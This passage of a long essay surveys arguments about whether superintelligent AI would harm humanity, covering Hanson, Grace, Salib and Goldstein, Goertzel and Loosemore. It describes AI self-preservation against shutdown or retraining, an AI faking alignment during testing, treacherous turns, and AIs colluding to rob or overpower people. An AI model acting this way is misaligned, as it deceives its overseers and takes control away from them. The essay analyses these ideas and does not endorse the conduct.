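People may also fear that richer newcomers will outbid them for scarce goods such as prime sea-view property. Similarly, a century earlier, someone who loved working with horses could see that cars would lower his wages. Shared values make the problem of being outbid worse, because newcomers who preferred mountains would leave the coast to us.

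That leaves war and theft, which Hanson took seriously. He said that people prevent them on a large scale by making commitments and monitoring important acts, and that these methods hardly depend on sympathy. The possibility that someone will rob us one day is a poor reason to exterminate them now.

Hanson mentioned in passing that horses did much worse than the people who loved them, because most horses could no longer earn enough to live on. People who fear superintelligence suspect that humans will end up like the horses. Hanson answered that interest rates had long been high and wages were far above subsistence, so modest savings now could keep many descendants alive if property rights stayed secure. Horses had neither savings nor rights, so the comparison does not refute him, but his argument depends entirely on property rights staying secure when the owners are weak.

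Hanson later added a note because readers had taken him to mean that robots were harmless or that their values made no difference. He meant that worrying about values distracted people from better precautions. He recommended that humans and machines live intermingled, so that they would form alliances with each other, and that they use the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between the two as possible.

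Karnofsky's remark that humans have not eradicated mosquitoes is a simpler reason for hope. People dislike mosquitoes and are far more powerful, so power and dislike don't guarantee extermination. But mosquitoes survive because wiping them out has taken more effort than people were willing to make, not because any agreement protects them, and people drain marshes without regard for them. Omohundro's chess robot would show us the same disregard, and wiping us out might take it much less effort.

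### When theft pays

On LessWrong, Katja Grace discussed Hanson's claim. She had doubted that law could protect people from far stronger machines, but she changed her mind somewhat after asking when a machine would find it worthwhile to rob a person.

Suppose a human owns property worth 100 to an AI. Taking it costs the AI 20, and if it leaves the owner alone, it can expect to gain 10 from the owner's future work. The AI gains more from theft, which brings in 100 − 20 = 80. The advantage of theft grows as machines improve, because they can use the land or energy better and need the owner's labour less.

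This calculation compares one machine with one person. Grace pointed out that law works by getting a large group to commit in advance to defending whoever is being robbed, so a strong thief faces a much stronger crowd. Suppose other AIs stop trusting a thief, and it loses 200 in dealings with them. Theft now yields 100 − 20 − 200 = −120, so the AI does better to take its 10 and leave the owner in peace. Any penalty above 70 would be enough, even if the AI is entirely indifferent to the owner.

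The crowd might instead agree to rob people together. Grace gave two reasons why that is hard, neither of which depends on human nature. A plotter has to win over a majority before anybody reports the plot, and those who hear of it risk punishment if they keep quiet. A successful raid also makes the next one easier, so a raider may later become a victim. An AI that owns 1,000 and gains 70 by robbing the property owner loses on average if the raid raises its own chance of losing everything by more than 7 percentage points.

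She admitted that compassion and conformity might also hold human societies together, and that machines might have less of either. The most important empirical question about Hanson's proposal is therefore whether law protects people even when others feel no kindness toward them. To answer it, she considered people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and members of hated minorities. She thought they usually fared better than they would without law, but said she had not looked into it extensively.

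### If the machines leave us out

The penalty of 200 applies only if other AIs regard theft from a human as a breach of the law. If they strictly keep their contracts with each other but don't count humans as parties, a thief loses no trust by robbing a human. The comparison returns to 80 against 10, and theft is again the better choice, even though the machines would still have an orderly and prosperous legal system.

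The AIs might also disagree among themselves. If the loss of trust is proportional to the share of AIs that object, theft becomes unprofitable when more than 35% of them do, because 35% of the full loss of 200 equals the gain of 70. People would therefore not need a majority of AIs on their side. But protection would fail suddenly, since a fall from 40% to 30% would make every such theft profitable at once.

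Grace argued that an obvious line between humans and machines would make a raid easier to organise, because a plotter could expect the other machines to take his side. The raiders also wouldn't have much reason to fear being next, since the line would give them a natural place to stop. She therefore hoped for a great variety of robots and robot-human mixtures, with trade and friendship between them, and warned against separate laws for humans and machines. Hanson's note about institutions amounts to the same advice.

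The advice is sensible, but people would have to follow it before they lost the power to insist on it. Human law shows how easily a legal system can leave some creatures out. It protects property in great detail, but somebody who clears a wood owes nothing to the birds. Hanson wrote that wild animals are hard to form productive relations with because they are not law-abiding. People, unlike wild animals, can keep contracts, but it is unclear whether much faster minds would find it worth the trouble to include us.

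The number of powerful machines also matters. Grace noted that three agents with as much power as everybody else combined could plan a takeover more easily than millions could. Human weakness would not matter as long as enough strong agents upheld the law. If one machine is stronger than all the rest together, the others cannot deter it, and the argument then depends on the dispute about takeoff.

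Hanson relied on the same condition in his interview with Hanania when they discussed Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence told to make an exact copy of a strawberry. Hanson accepted that a lone system without limits might destroy much else in the process. But he argued that if a million such systems existed, each would have to make its strawberry "while not pissing off all the other million AIs". That helps us only if some of those AIs care what happens to people.

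### Rules are easier to check than values

Grace's second argument for law is that shared values are hard to verify. She granted that shared values would be far better in principle. You gain a lot from trading with the world economy, but you would gain much more if its main aim were to please you. She argued, however, that nobody can reliably predict how a much more intelligent agent will pursue its aims, so it is hard to tell from its actions what those aims are.

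She compared AIs to companies, which are already more capable than any one person. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but it is practically impossible to tell whether its policy on breaks is close to the best one by some agreed set of values. So governments control companies with rules. She also suspected that people who want to give an AI human values picture themselves as its builders, while everybody else would have to trust whoever built it.

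Hanson argued that rules matter more than values if people other than the first AI's programmers still have a say, as he expected. If that AI is so powerful that only its programmers have any say, he thought values matter most.

An experiment by Anthropic supports her point about verification. Its researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude to have an unwanted goal, and during testing the model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it passed. Because the researchers put the goal there, the result shows that tests can miss bad values but not how often bad values arise.

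### Rights for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, is the most developed recent version of the legal argument. It proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. The aim is human safety rather than the welfare of AIs.

Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company has every reason to switch it off when it can have one with 80% overlap. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and governments would back the company. They model this as a game between humans and AIs, in which attacking means disempowering the other side for good. For humans, that includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

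| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans do better by attacking whether the AIs attack them (1,000 instead of 0) or leave them alone (5,000 instead of 3,000). The same holds for the AIs, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only the order of the numbers matters.

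Threatening the AIs with punishment adds little, because they already expect to be switched off. A promise never to switch them off is hard to believe, since people may break it as AIs become more capable. A peace treaty fails too, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein see more promise in small deals. For example, people might give an AI some computing power to use as it likes in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and once an AI owns something, a court can take it away.

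With these payoffs, trade makes peace possible only if it raises the value of peace above 5,000 for each side. If trade added 500 a year, that would take over four years. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. So peace also requires each side to expect it of the other, which was Hanson's point about total war.

Unlike Grace's model, this one treats all AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic, because millions of copies with identical goals could act as one. Without the other AIs that punish a thief in Grace's model, human courts and police have to do the enforcing. The argument therefore covers AIs of "moderate power", which are strong enough to have a chance of beating humanity but weak enough to fear losing. AIs that could reliably overpower us might have no use for anything we offer.

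They expect the middle range to be wide because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by hiring them for less valuable tasks, which frees its time for more valuable ones. This is sound economics, but it guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile. The wage may still be too low to feed a person, as Hanson's example of horses illustrates.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* takes up Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AIs that ask for autonomy, but admits that granting legal rights in response to signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular. Some opponents of robot rights also think corporate rights are the closest comparison, but they see this as a reason to refuse rights to robots, because they blame corporate rights for undermining the rights of workers, consumers and voters. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the worry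 that AIs would use contracts to gain power, but reply that the incentives for peace should outweigh it.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that an AI expecting to grow stronger can agree to terms today and demand better ones later, so people have little reason to trust the agreement and some reason to strike early. It also points out that enemies limit a war by sparing things both sides have, such as cities and civilians, and that an AI may have neither.

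## Ben Goertzel's reply to the "Scary Idea"

Hanson judged the Institute's argument as an economist. Ben Goertzel was trying to build an AGI himself, so for him it was also an implied accusation that he would kill everybody if he succeeded.

In 2008 the Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that began with Novamente's code. Goertzel took the title of the Institute's Director of Research, though he never directed any of its research apart from OpenCog. The Institute lost interest in the project after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

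In 2010 Goertzel blogged about his current AGI work, and many people influenced by the Institute commented that building an AGI without a proof of its friendliness was much the same as killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct tie to the Institute, but he received many similar comments, and others wrote to him privately. He replied on 29 October 2010 with a long post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

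Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that people who progress toward advanced AGI without a design for a "provably non-dangerous" one are highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He included "involuntary" because he hoped that people, himself included, would one day be able to choose to become something more than human. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could too, but he objected to "highly likely" and to "provably". He pointed out that anyone who fully accepted the idea would have to stop building AGI and even stop publishing theories of how to build it.

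### His version of the argument

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to turn quickly into something with little respect for them.
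3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that made a mind reluctant to crush others. He was no more confident of this than of its opposite.

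LessWrong commenters discussed this possibility in a thread named after his post, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). One argued that a mind needs empathy to get beyond a certain level of intelligence, since without it the mind would miss endless chances for profitable cooperation. Another asked how much empathy the commenter had for an *E. coli* bacterium, and the answer was zero. Someone else brought up comparative advantage, and a reply pointed out that it shows why trading with a weaker partner is better than ignoring it, but not why trading is better than taking the partner apart and building something more useful from the pieces.

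Goertzel doubted the second premise because human values have changed a great deal, already take many forms, and seemed to him fairly robust. A commenter answered that he had misunderstood the word "fragile", and that the main difficulty was getting anything like human values into a machine, which most AGI programmers underestimated. I think the commenter was right. Human values have changed among creatures with much the same brains and bodies, and this is weak evidence about a machine that starts with an approximation of those values.

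Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong opinion about the fourth premise. He thought the odds would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

### How likely is likely enough?

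Goertzel's main complaint was that the Institute's supporters kept treating a possible disaster as a probable one. Suppose the chance of a hard takeoff is 50%, and the chance that it would kill everyone is 40%. The chance of extinction by this route is then 20%. Reaching 90% would require both numbers to be around 95%. Modest doubts about each step are therefore enough to reject the Scary Idea as he defined it.

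But a 20% chance of extinction would still be an excellent reason to stop, and Goertzel had heard this reply several times. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he recalled a guest lecture Anna Salamon gave in 2010 to a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he challenged her, she said he must at least admit the risk was not zero, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had been through nearly the same exchange with several others from the Institute, including Yudkowsky, and he thought it dishonest to make the strong claim and then retreat to the weak one.

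Goertzel answered the weak claim by arguing that delay is dangerous too. He worried more about nasty people using early AGIs for destruction than about a hard takeoff. He also suspected that humans could not manage their other technologies without help from AGI, which might cure diseases and extend life. He turned the Holocaust comment around, saying that if you avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries, "then you're killing my grandma".

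Part of the disagreement is about whose interests to count. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) wrote that it made a big difference to him personally whether a benevolent AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300, since he would probably be alive in 2030. For humanity as a whole, a few centuries might hardly matter. A person who wants to live to see AGI can sensibly accept a risk that somebody thinking about all future generations would refuse, but everybody else would bear that risk too.

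### Why he gave up on proofs

Goertzel did not think anyone could build a provably safe AGI, and he first asked what "provably" meant. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, so "provably safe" must mean safe under assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. Nobody had said whether that party was most of the world's scientists or the Institute itself. The assumptions would include the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for humans to reach an IQ of 333 before eating them.

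These points count against a guarantee about outcomes in the world. In its more careful statements, the Institute promised only a proof that the machine would keep trying for the right thing. Goertzel's next objection applies even to this weaker promise. A proof that a system will pursue goal G is useful only if G matches what we mean by safety, and he doubted that anybody could turn that everyday idea into a precise G. He thought people know their values mostly through practice, empathy and remembered experience, and can put only a little of this knowledge into words.

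Goertzel called Yudkowsky's proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, "incredibly infeasible". Under that proposal, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Goertzel admitted that his alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, came with no guarantees either.

This fits badly with his doubts that human values are fragile. If they are so fuzzy that nobody can state them, a programmer who tries will probably get them wrong, as the Institute had argued. Goertzel proposed that the AGI learn values by interacting with people. That might avoid the problem of writing them down, but the AGI could still learn the wrong thing, as the Army's neural network did when it learned from examples to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

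His last objection was mainly that a provable machine would need too much computation to run. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would have to be unpredictable to some degree, and said that neuroscience and his own design work both supported this. GOLEM, his design for a superintelligence that rewrites itself, was an exception. He thought it might plausibly keep its original goals through repeated rewrites, but it would waste so much computation that nobody could build it in the near future, and perhaps nobody ever could. He still considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public. Karnofsky also came to doubt that proofs would make an AGI safe.

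### Build, study, then decide

Goertzel agreed that AGI ethics was a very important problem, but he doubted that theory alone would solve it. He wanted researchers to build early AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study the ethics of these systems as well as their thinking, and use the results to work toward a solid theory. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff or pausing AGI development.

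A third option was an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would watch over the human race and stop AGI and other technologies from going wrong. Muehlhauser and Salamon had suggested that its makers would first need to work out how to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. In the dialogue, Goertzel answered that a nanny could be much smarter than humans without being designed for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser doubted this because he agreed with Omohundro that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves.

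Goertzel later admitted that the AI nanny would be a kind of police state, though he hoped for a compassionate one that had also abolished material scarcity. But a machine able to stop every dangerous project on Earth would have to be extremely trustworthy, and people could judge its trustworthiness only from the results of earlier experiments.

Goertzel himself saw a more basic difficulty with the plan. If an early AGI can suddenly take off, there could be no chance to run a second experiment. He replied only that he did not "buy" the Scary Idea. So the plan is safe if he was right that AGI would develop gradually, but he had given little evidence for this beyond his own expectation.

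The LessWrong commenters treated this as a question of software testing. One wrote that programs nearly always go wrong in situations nobody has tested, even accounting programs, so an untested AGI would probably have bugs in the part meant to stop it killing us. The Institute's supporters objected to testing it because an AI that might take off could do so during the test. "That just sounds crazy to me," another commenter replied, and asked whether these people were programmers. The supporters accepted that testing the parts separately might be safe, but they worried about running the whole system.

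Another person thought that people able to build an intelligent machine should also be able to build a test harness that could hold it. This does not follow, because although a machine is usually easier to hold than to build, this one might be cleverer than the people who built the harness.

Even with a secure harness, researchers would be relying on another untested assumption, that an AGI's behaviour while weak shows how it will behave when strong. If an unsafe AI would hide its real goal, as the Institute had argued, the robot butlers could pass every ethical test and researchers could still learn nothing useful about their successors.

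Other commenters took positions between Goertzel's and the Institute's. One described the effect of rigour on risk as U-shaped, because too little ensures disaster and too much ensures that a less careful project finishes first. Another proposed putting a few dozen AGIs with IQs of 180 to 220 in a box and having them design a Friendly AI, with a proof for humans to check. The AGIs could suggest improved versions of themselves, but only people could run the new code. The commenter thought that, with a lead of about a year over reckless rivals, this would be safer than building no AGI until somebody had a proof. Asked how to limit the machines' IQs, the commenter proposed keeping people in the self-improvement loop, but had no idea how to limit AIs that others were building in secret.

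### Mickey Mouse and the random mind

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Goertzel spent much of their dialogue on a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos", but Muehlhauser did not know what that meant. Both men had defined intelligence as, roughly, skill at achieving goals, and on that definition a highly intelligent machine could have any goal. Muehlhauser asked whether such a machine would decide to change its goal and, like Omohundro, thought it would not.

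Goertzel's better answer was that such a machine might be impossible to build. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligence would run partly on processes that its goals don't control, and these might cause its goals to drift. He strongly suspected that a machine with a goal involving Mickey Mouse would drift away from it. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said the Institute had none for the opposite view. But drift is not reassuring, because it could also lead a machine away from the goal of being kind to us.

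Goertzel rejected Omohundro's basic AI drives as well. He said the argument rested on evolution and would hold only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, which he did not expect. This objection does not account for Omohundro's chess robot, which has reason to block its off switch even though it has no rivals. Goertzel also doubted that real machines would pursue goals so strictly, which is the more relevant objection.

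Goertzel was right that nobody was planning to pick a mind at random. He wanted to give an AGI goals that looked Friendly and a roughly human-like way of thinking, then raise it with care and bring it into society. We can infer little about the minds engineers will deliberately make from how rare kindness is among all possible minds. The Institute's better argument was that engineers could try to give an AI the right goal and fail, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to value smiling faces. Goertzel had little to say about this argument in the dialogue.

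Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition many of its people shared. The argument did not have to be mathematical; he would have welcomed careful philosophy like Chalmers's writing on the Singularity. Muehlhauser said he had the same complaint. He stated publicly that the idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He also promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

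### Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil

In his 2010 post, Goertzel claimed that most other knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with the Institute's perspective also rejected the Scary Idea. He gave Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as examples.

Hanson did reject it, but mainly because he did not believe one AI would suddenly take over. That made him a poor ally for Goertzel, who by 2012 had written the article *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. Kurzweil fits the claim better, since Goertzel described him as expecting people to merge with their machines, so there would be no contest of "us versus them".

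Bostrom turned out to be a bad example for Goertzel's 2010 claim. In a 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, Goertzel wrote that Bostrom had presented the Scary Idea "more rigorously and soberly" than anyone at the Institute. He also noted that the book never explicitly says that AGIs built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone, so the 2010 claim may have been true in a narrow sense. But he thought the book suggested as much throughout. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Goertzel thought it showed only that doom is possible.

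Goertzel had the same complaint about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. He answered that, according to classical thermodynamics, a person's head could in principle turn into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, but that people don't plan for this because it is extremely unlikely. He wanted to know which goals real machines would probably have, and thought that depended on how people built and taught them.

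The review also covered Bostrom's example of a badly specified goal, in which people tell an AI to make them smile and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Goertzel saw this as a problem for AIs with explicit utility functions or reward signals. He thought an AI that absorbed human values by living among people might avoid it, but granted that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

By this time the two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Goertzel summed up the views of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in six points and tended to agree with the first four. The fourth was that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals, if free to modify itself, would probably end up with different goals. He partly accepted the fifth, that its new goals would most likely have little to do with human values, but mainly rejected the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race.

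In 2010 Goertzel had said he could not estimate how a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would turn out. He later conceded that the AGI would probably lose its original goals, but hoped that a superintelligence indifferent to us might find "some alternative playground" that we cannot detect and leave us alone. He said that people could no more know this than ants can predict whether a civilisation arriving on their continent will destroy their colonies. If we are that ignorant, we have no reason to expect the good outcome either. Goertzel acknowledged that he was relying on intuition, and accused Bostrom and Yudkowsky of hiding their own reliance on it behind words like "probably".

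Goertzel's political objection was stronger. Bostrom had considered a closely controlled international project to build superintelligence, whose scientists might have to live cut off from the rest of the world. Bostrom wrote that, in principle, humanity could sponsor the project through the United Nations and employ a single scientist. Goertzel called this way of thinking "Friendly AI vanguardism" and quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called it "the highway to tyranny". Goertzel preferred open-source development, which would draw on many more people's ideas and probably produce several AGIs that had to coordinate with one another. He accepted that anybody could then copy the code and use it to make killer robots.

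### His answer to the 2025 book

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel replied with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, and by 1 October Clark (2025) had quoted his rebuttal with approval on a mailing list, in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*. Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company Webmind in New York in 2000 to persuade him to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about its safety. He also recalled that Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI, on the same visit.

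Goertzel said that his reply was largely the one he had given in 2010. He still accepted that nobody could rule out extinction, and still denied that this made extinction nearly certain. His new claim was that large language models had shown that intelligence and values are connected. Developers can influence the models' behavior through training, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values. He added that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals do.

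Developers can shape a model's behaviour through training, which is encouraging. But if they can train a model to be kind, they can probably train it to be cruel, in which case its values depend more on its training than on its intelligence. That is close to the orthogonality thesis. The comparison with mammals has a similar weakness, since a clever person can be a psychopath, as somebody pointed out in the LessWrong thread fifteen years earlier.

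Goertzel also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader corrected him in the comments, pointing out that the book warns about a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current technologies. Goertzel partly agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about those technologies. He did not think that larger language models would lead to AGI, and was building a different system, Hyperon, which he hoped would be capable of reflection and moral judgement. He still expected AGI around 2029. His greatest fear was that talk of doom would drive development underground or give a small elite control of it.

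### How much of his plan came true

AI companies now do much of what Goertzel proposed in the first half of his plan. They build a system without proving it safe, test its behaviour and abilities, and use the results when they train the next one. They rely heavily on examples and human feedback to teach it how to behave, which is closer to his idea of learning values through interaction than to a formal goal written in advance. No early system has suddenly taken over the world, and progress has so far been gradual enough for researchers to study one generation before the next arrives. This supports Goertzel against the people who told him that the experiments themselves would be fatal.

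There is less evidence on whether good behaviour in a weak system will last. Goertzel suggested in 2015 that researchers could study "treacherous turns", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike, by experimenting on AIs below human level. Researchers have begun to do this. Anthropic, for example, experimented on a version of Claude that it had deliberately given an unwanted goal. But Goertzel also wanted to know when such behaviour arises without anyone planting it, and whether a good relationship between an AI and its makers makes it less likely.

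Most of the second half of Goertzel's plan has not happened. Researchers have many findings about how models behave, but no theory solid enough to predict what a much more capable model will do. Goertzel also expected humanity to review the evidence together and consider a pause before anyone went further. Instead, companies hold much of the evidence, and each largely decides for itself whether to train the next model.

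## Richard Loosemore's case that the feared AI is incoherent

Goertzel thought the machine in the Institute's argument was unlikely, but Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, thought it was self-contradictory. Loosemore accepted that AI could advance quickly, and had written *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* with Goertzel. He rejected premise 4, that people will give an AI goals that miss what they want and that it will pursue those goals as written. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would be too clever to act on such an obvious mistake. He was taking up a 2006 dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin.

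### Hibbard and the smiley faces

In a 2001 article, Hibbard had proposed giving superintelligent machines emotions instead of laws. Builders would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward the machines and unhappiness would punish them.

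Yudkowsky quoted this proposal in the draft of his chapter as an example of technical failure, alongside the story about the Army's tank detector. He suggested that Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed a network like the Army's. He wrote that by the time anybody could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do. He had also given up hard-wiring, and since 2004 had favoured two parallel learning processes. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded when people are happy, as measured by the first.

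Yudkowsky replied the next day that the problem affected this kind of learning in general, and that Hibbard had not described any algorithm that avoided it. He argued that a young AI could not fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, so nobody would get the chance to teach it that they were bad examples. Once it could, their vast number would outweigh its makers' frowns.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He argued that a network that mistook cloudy skies for tanks was not intelligent, but the smiley-face machine was supposed to be brilliant at everything except recognising people, which any child can do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a page he put up for readers of Yudkowsky's chapter, Hibbard (2006) called these assumptions contradictory and said that Yudkowsky preferred drama to reason. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky later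 described the reply as indignant.

In his best answer, an email of 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a human smile. An ordinary computer could too, because the two pictures contain different pixels. But nothing in a picture shows which group the programmers wanted it to go in. If the Army had wanted to detect cloudy days and got a tank detector, the programmers would have called that network stupid too.

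In his example, the training set has three human smiles that the programmers marked as right, and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, that they marked as wrong. The machine then becomes more advanced and encounters new things, including galaxies, two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. Two rules fit the training set perfectly, but one accepts only the two new human smiles and the other accepts all five smiling things. Neither the new data nor extra computing power can show which rule the programmers had in mind, because the missing information is about the programmers.

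Hibbard answered that people routinely rely on each other's classifications and mostly agree. If an AI's learning is rewarded by agreement with people, a sufficiently intelligent AI will learn the human consensus, and nearly everyone agrees that a tiny smiley face is not a human. This is a good reply to the example because the human consensus would supply the missing information.

Hibbard's reply is weaker against another example in the same email, where Yudkowsky imagined the AI building tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and counting the noise as agreement. An AI could know that people don't regard a speaker as a person who agrees with them, but whether it would build the speakers anyway depends on what it is rewarded for. Hibbard kept returning to what the AI would be able to learn, while Yudkowsky was asking what goals it would pursue, and their emails never settled how one would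 lead to the other. Hibbard made modest claims for his own design, though. He thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and said he would intervene if somebody tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article.

### Three monsters

Loosemore agreed with Hibbard. His paper for a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave mocking names to three stories about dangerous AI. The "Gobbling Psychopath" was Omohundro's machine, which resists shutdown and seizes resources. The "Smiley Tiling Berserker" was Yudkowsky's. The "Maverick Nanny" came from the psychologist Gary Marcus. He had written in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Muehlhauser had published a version for MIRI in which a superintelligence rewires people's brains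 so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet Muehlhauser thought that a superintelligence might. Loosemore also complained that the people Marcus praised for working on the problem were often the ones who had invented or were publicizing these stories.

The comparison with insanity is weaker than it seems. One LessWrong commenter said he knew people who would choose permanent artificial pleasure for themselves if they could. He disagreed with them but had not found an argument that reliably changed their minds. Forcing a drip on everyone is much worse than choosing one, but that is also a judgement about values. Loosemore accepted that he could not rest his case on human values and said his objection was purely about logic.

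Loosemore's first logical objection was about code that checks the AI's motives. In a 2011 paper that he quotes, Yudkowsky called it an extremely good idea to have an AI compare its goals with its programmers' intentions, but warned that this code could also go wrong. If the goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, the AI might satisfy them most by rewiring their brains.

Loosemore found this absurd, because an AI that has to check with its programmers before it acts would have to check before it rewired them. In the longer version of the paper that IEET published in July 2014, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks every other consideration. Designers could easily give efficiency a low priority, he wrote, so Yudkowsky had "designed the machine to fail".

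Yudkowsky and Loosemore were describing different machines. Yudkowsky's has its programmers' satisfaction as its goal, so it is obeying its instructions when it rewires the programmers. Loosemore's must ask before it acts, which would prevent the rewiring and clearly makes it the better design. But it is better because a designer thought of the problem and wrote the right rule, as the Institute said designers would have to do.

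### Logical minds and swarms

Loosemore thought his opponents believed such machines were possible because they were picturing one kind of mind, which he named "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system stores its knowledge as symbols, each standing for something definite in the world. It joins the symbols into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and derives further statements by rules. A separate component holds its goals, also as statements, and breaks them into smaller goals it can carry out. This component also scores every possible state of the world and steers toward the highest expected score. Loosemore traced the design back to the planning programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research.

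Loosemore preferred a design he called swarm relaxation. Its basic elements need not stand for anything by themselves. Each has its own internal machinery and is linked to many others by weak constraints, which the system can break if enough other constraints oppose them. The elements keep changing until they satisfy as many constraints as they can. He took the idea from the neural network research of James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton in the 1980s, and he thought it described human thinking best.

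A logical AI might judge whether a forced drip counts as making people happy by one definition, such as a level of dopamine. In a swarm, dopamine would be one consideration among thousands. Others would be that people scream when the machine comes near, that happy people usually have friends and things to do, and that people who care about someone don't tie them down. The plan would violate so many of these constraints that the system could not settle on it. The system would manage its goals in the same way, so no single badly written sentence could ruin them.

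Loosemore then counted the working examples of each kind. Nobody had built a logical AI with anything like human-level general intelligence, but he counted "approximately seven billion" swarm relaxation intelligences, meaning human beings.

The joke has a serious point, since humans show that general intelligence can work without a written utility function. But they are poor evidence that such intelligence is safe. Some people kill others because it suits them, and nobody has seen how a human would behave with the powers a superintelligence might have. Loosemore also admitted in the IEET version that nobody had built the kind of artificial system he proposed, so his claim that such systems would be "inherently stable" had no example to support it.

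### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

In his main argument, Loosemore claimed that his opponents tacitly assumed a logical AI would treat any conclusion it reached as beyond question, even when people told it that it had made a mistake. He called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under the doctrine, the AI can be uncertain, for example by giving a conclusion a probability of 80%, but once it has reached the conclusion, no later evidence can make it wonder whether its own reasoning went wrong.

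His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine able to overpower humanity must be extremely intelligent.
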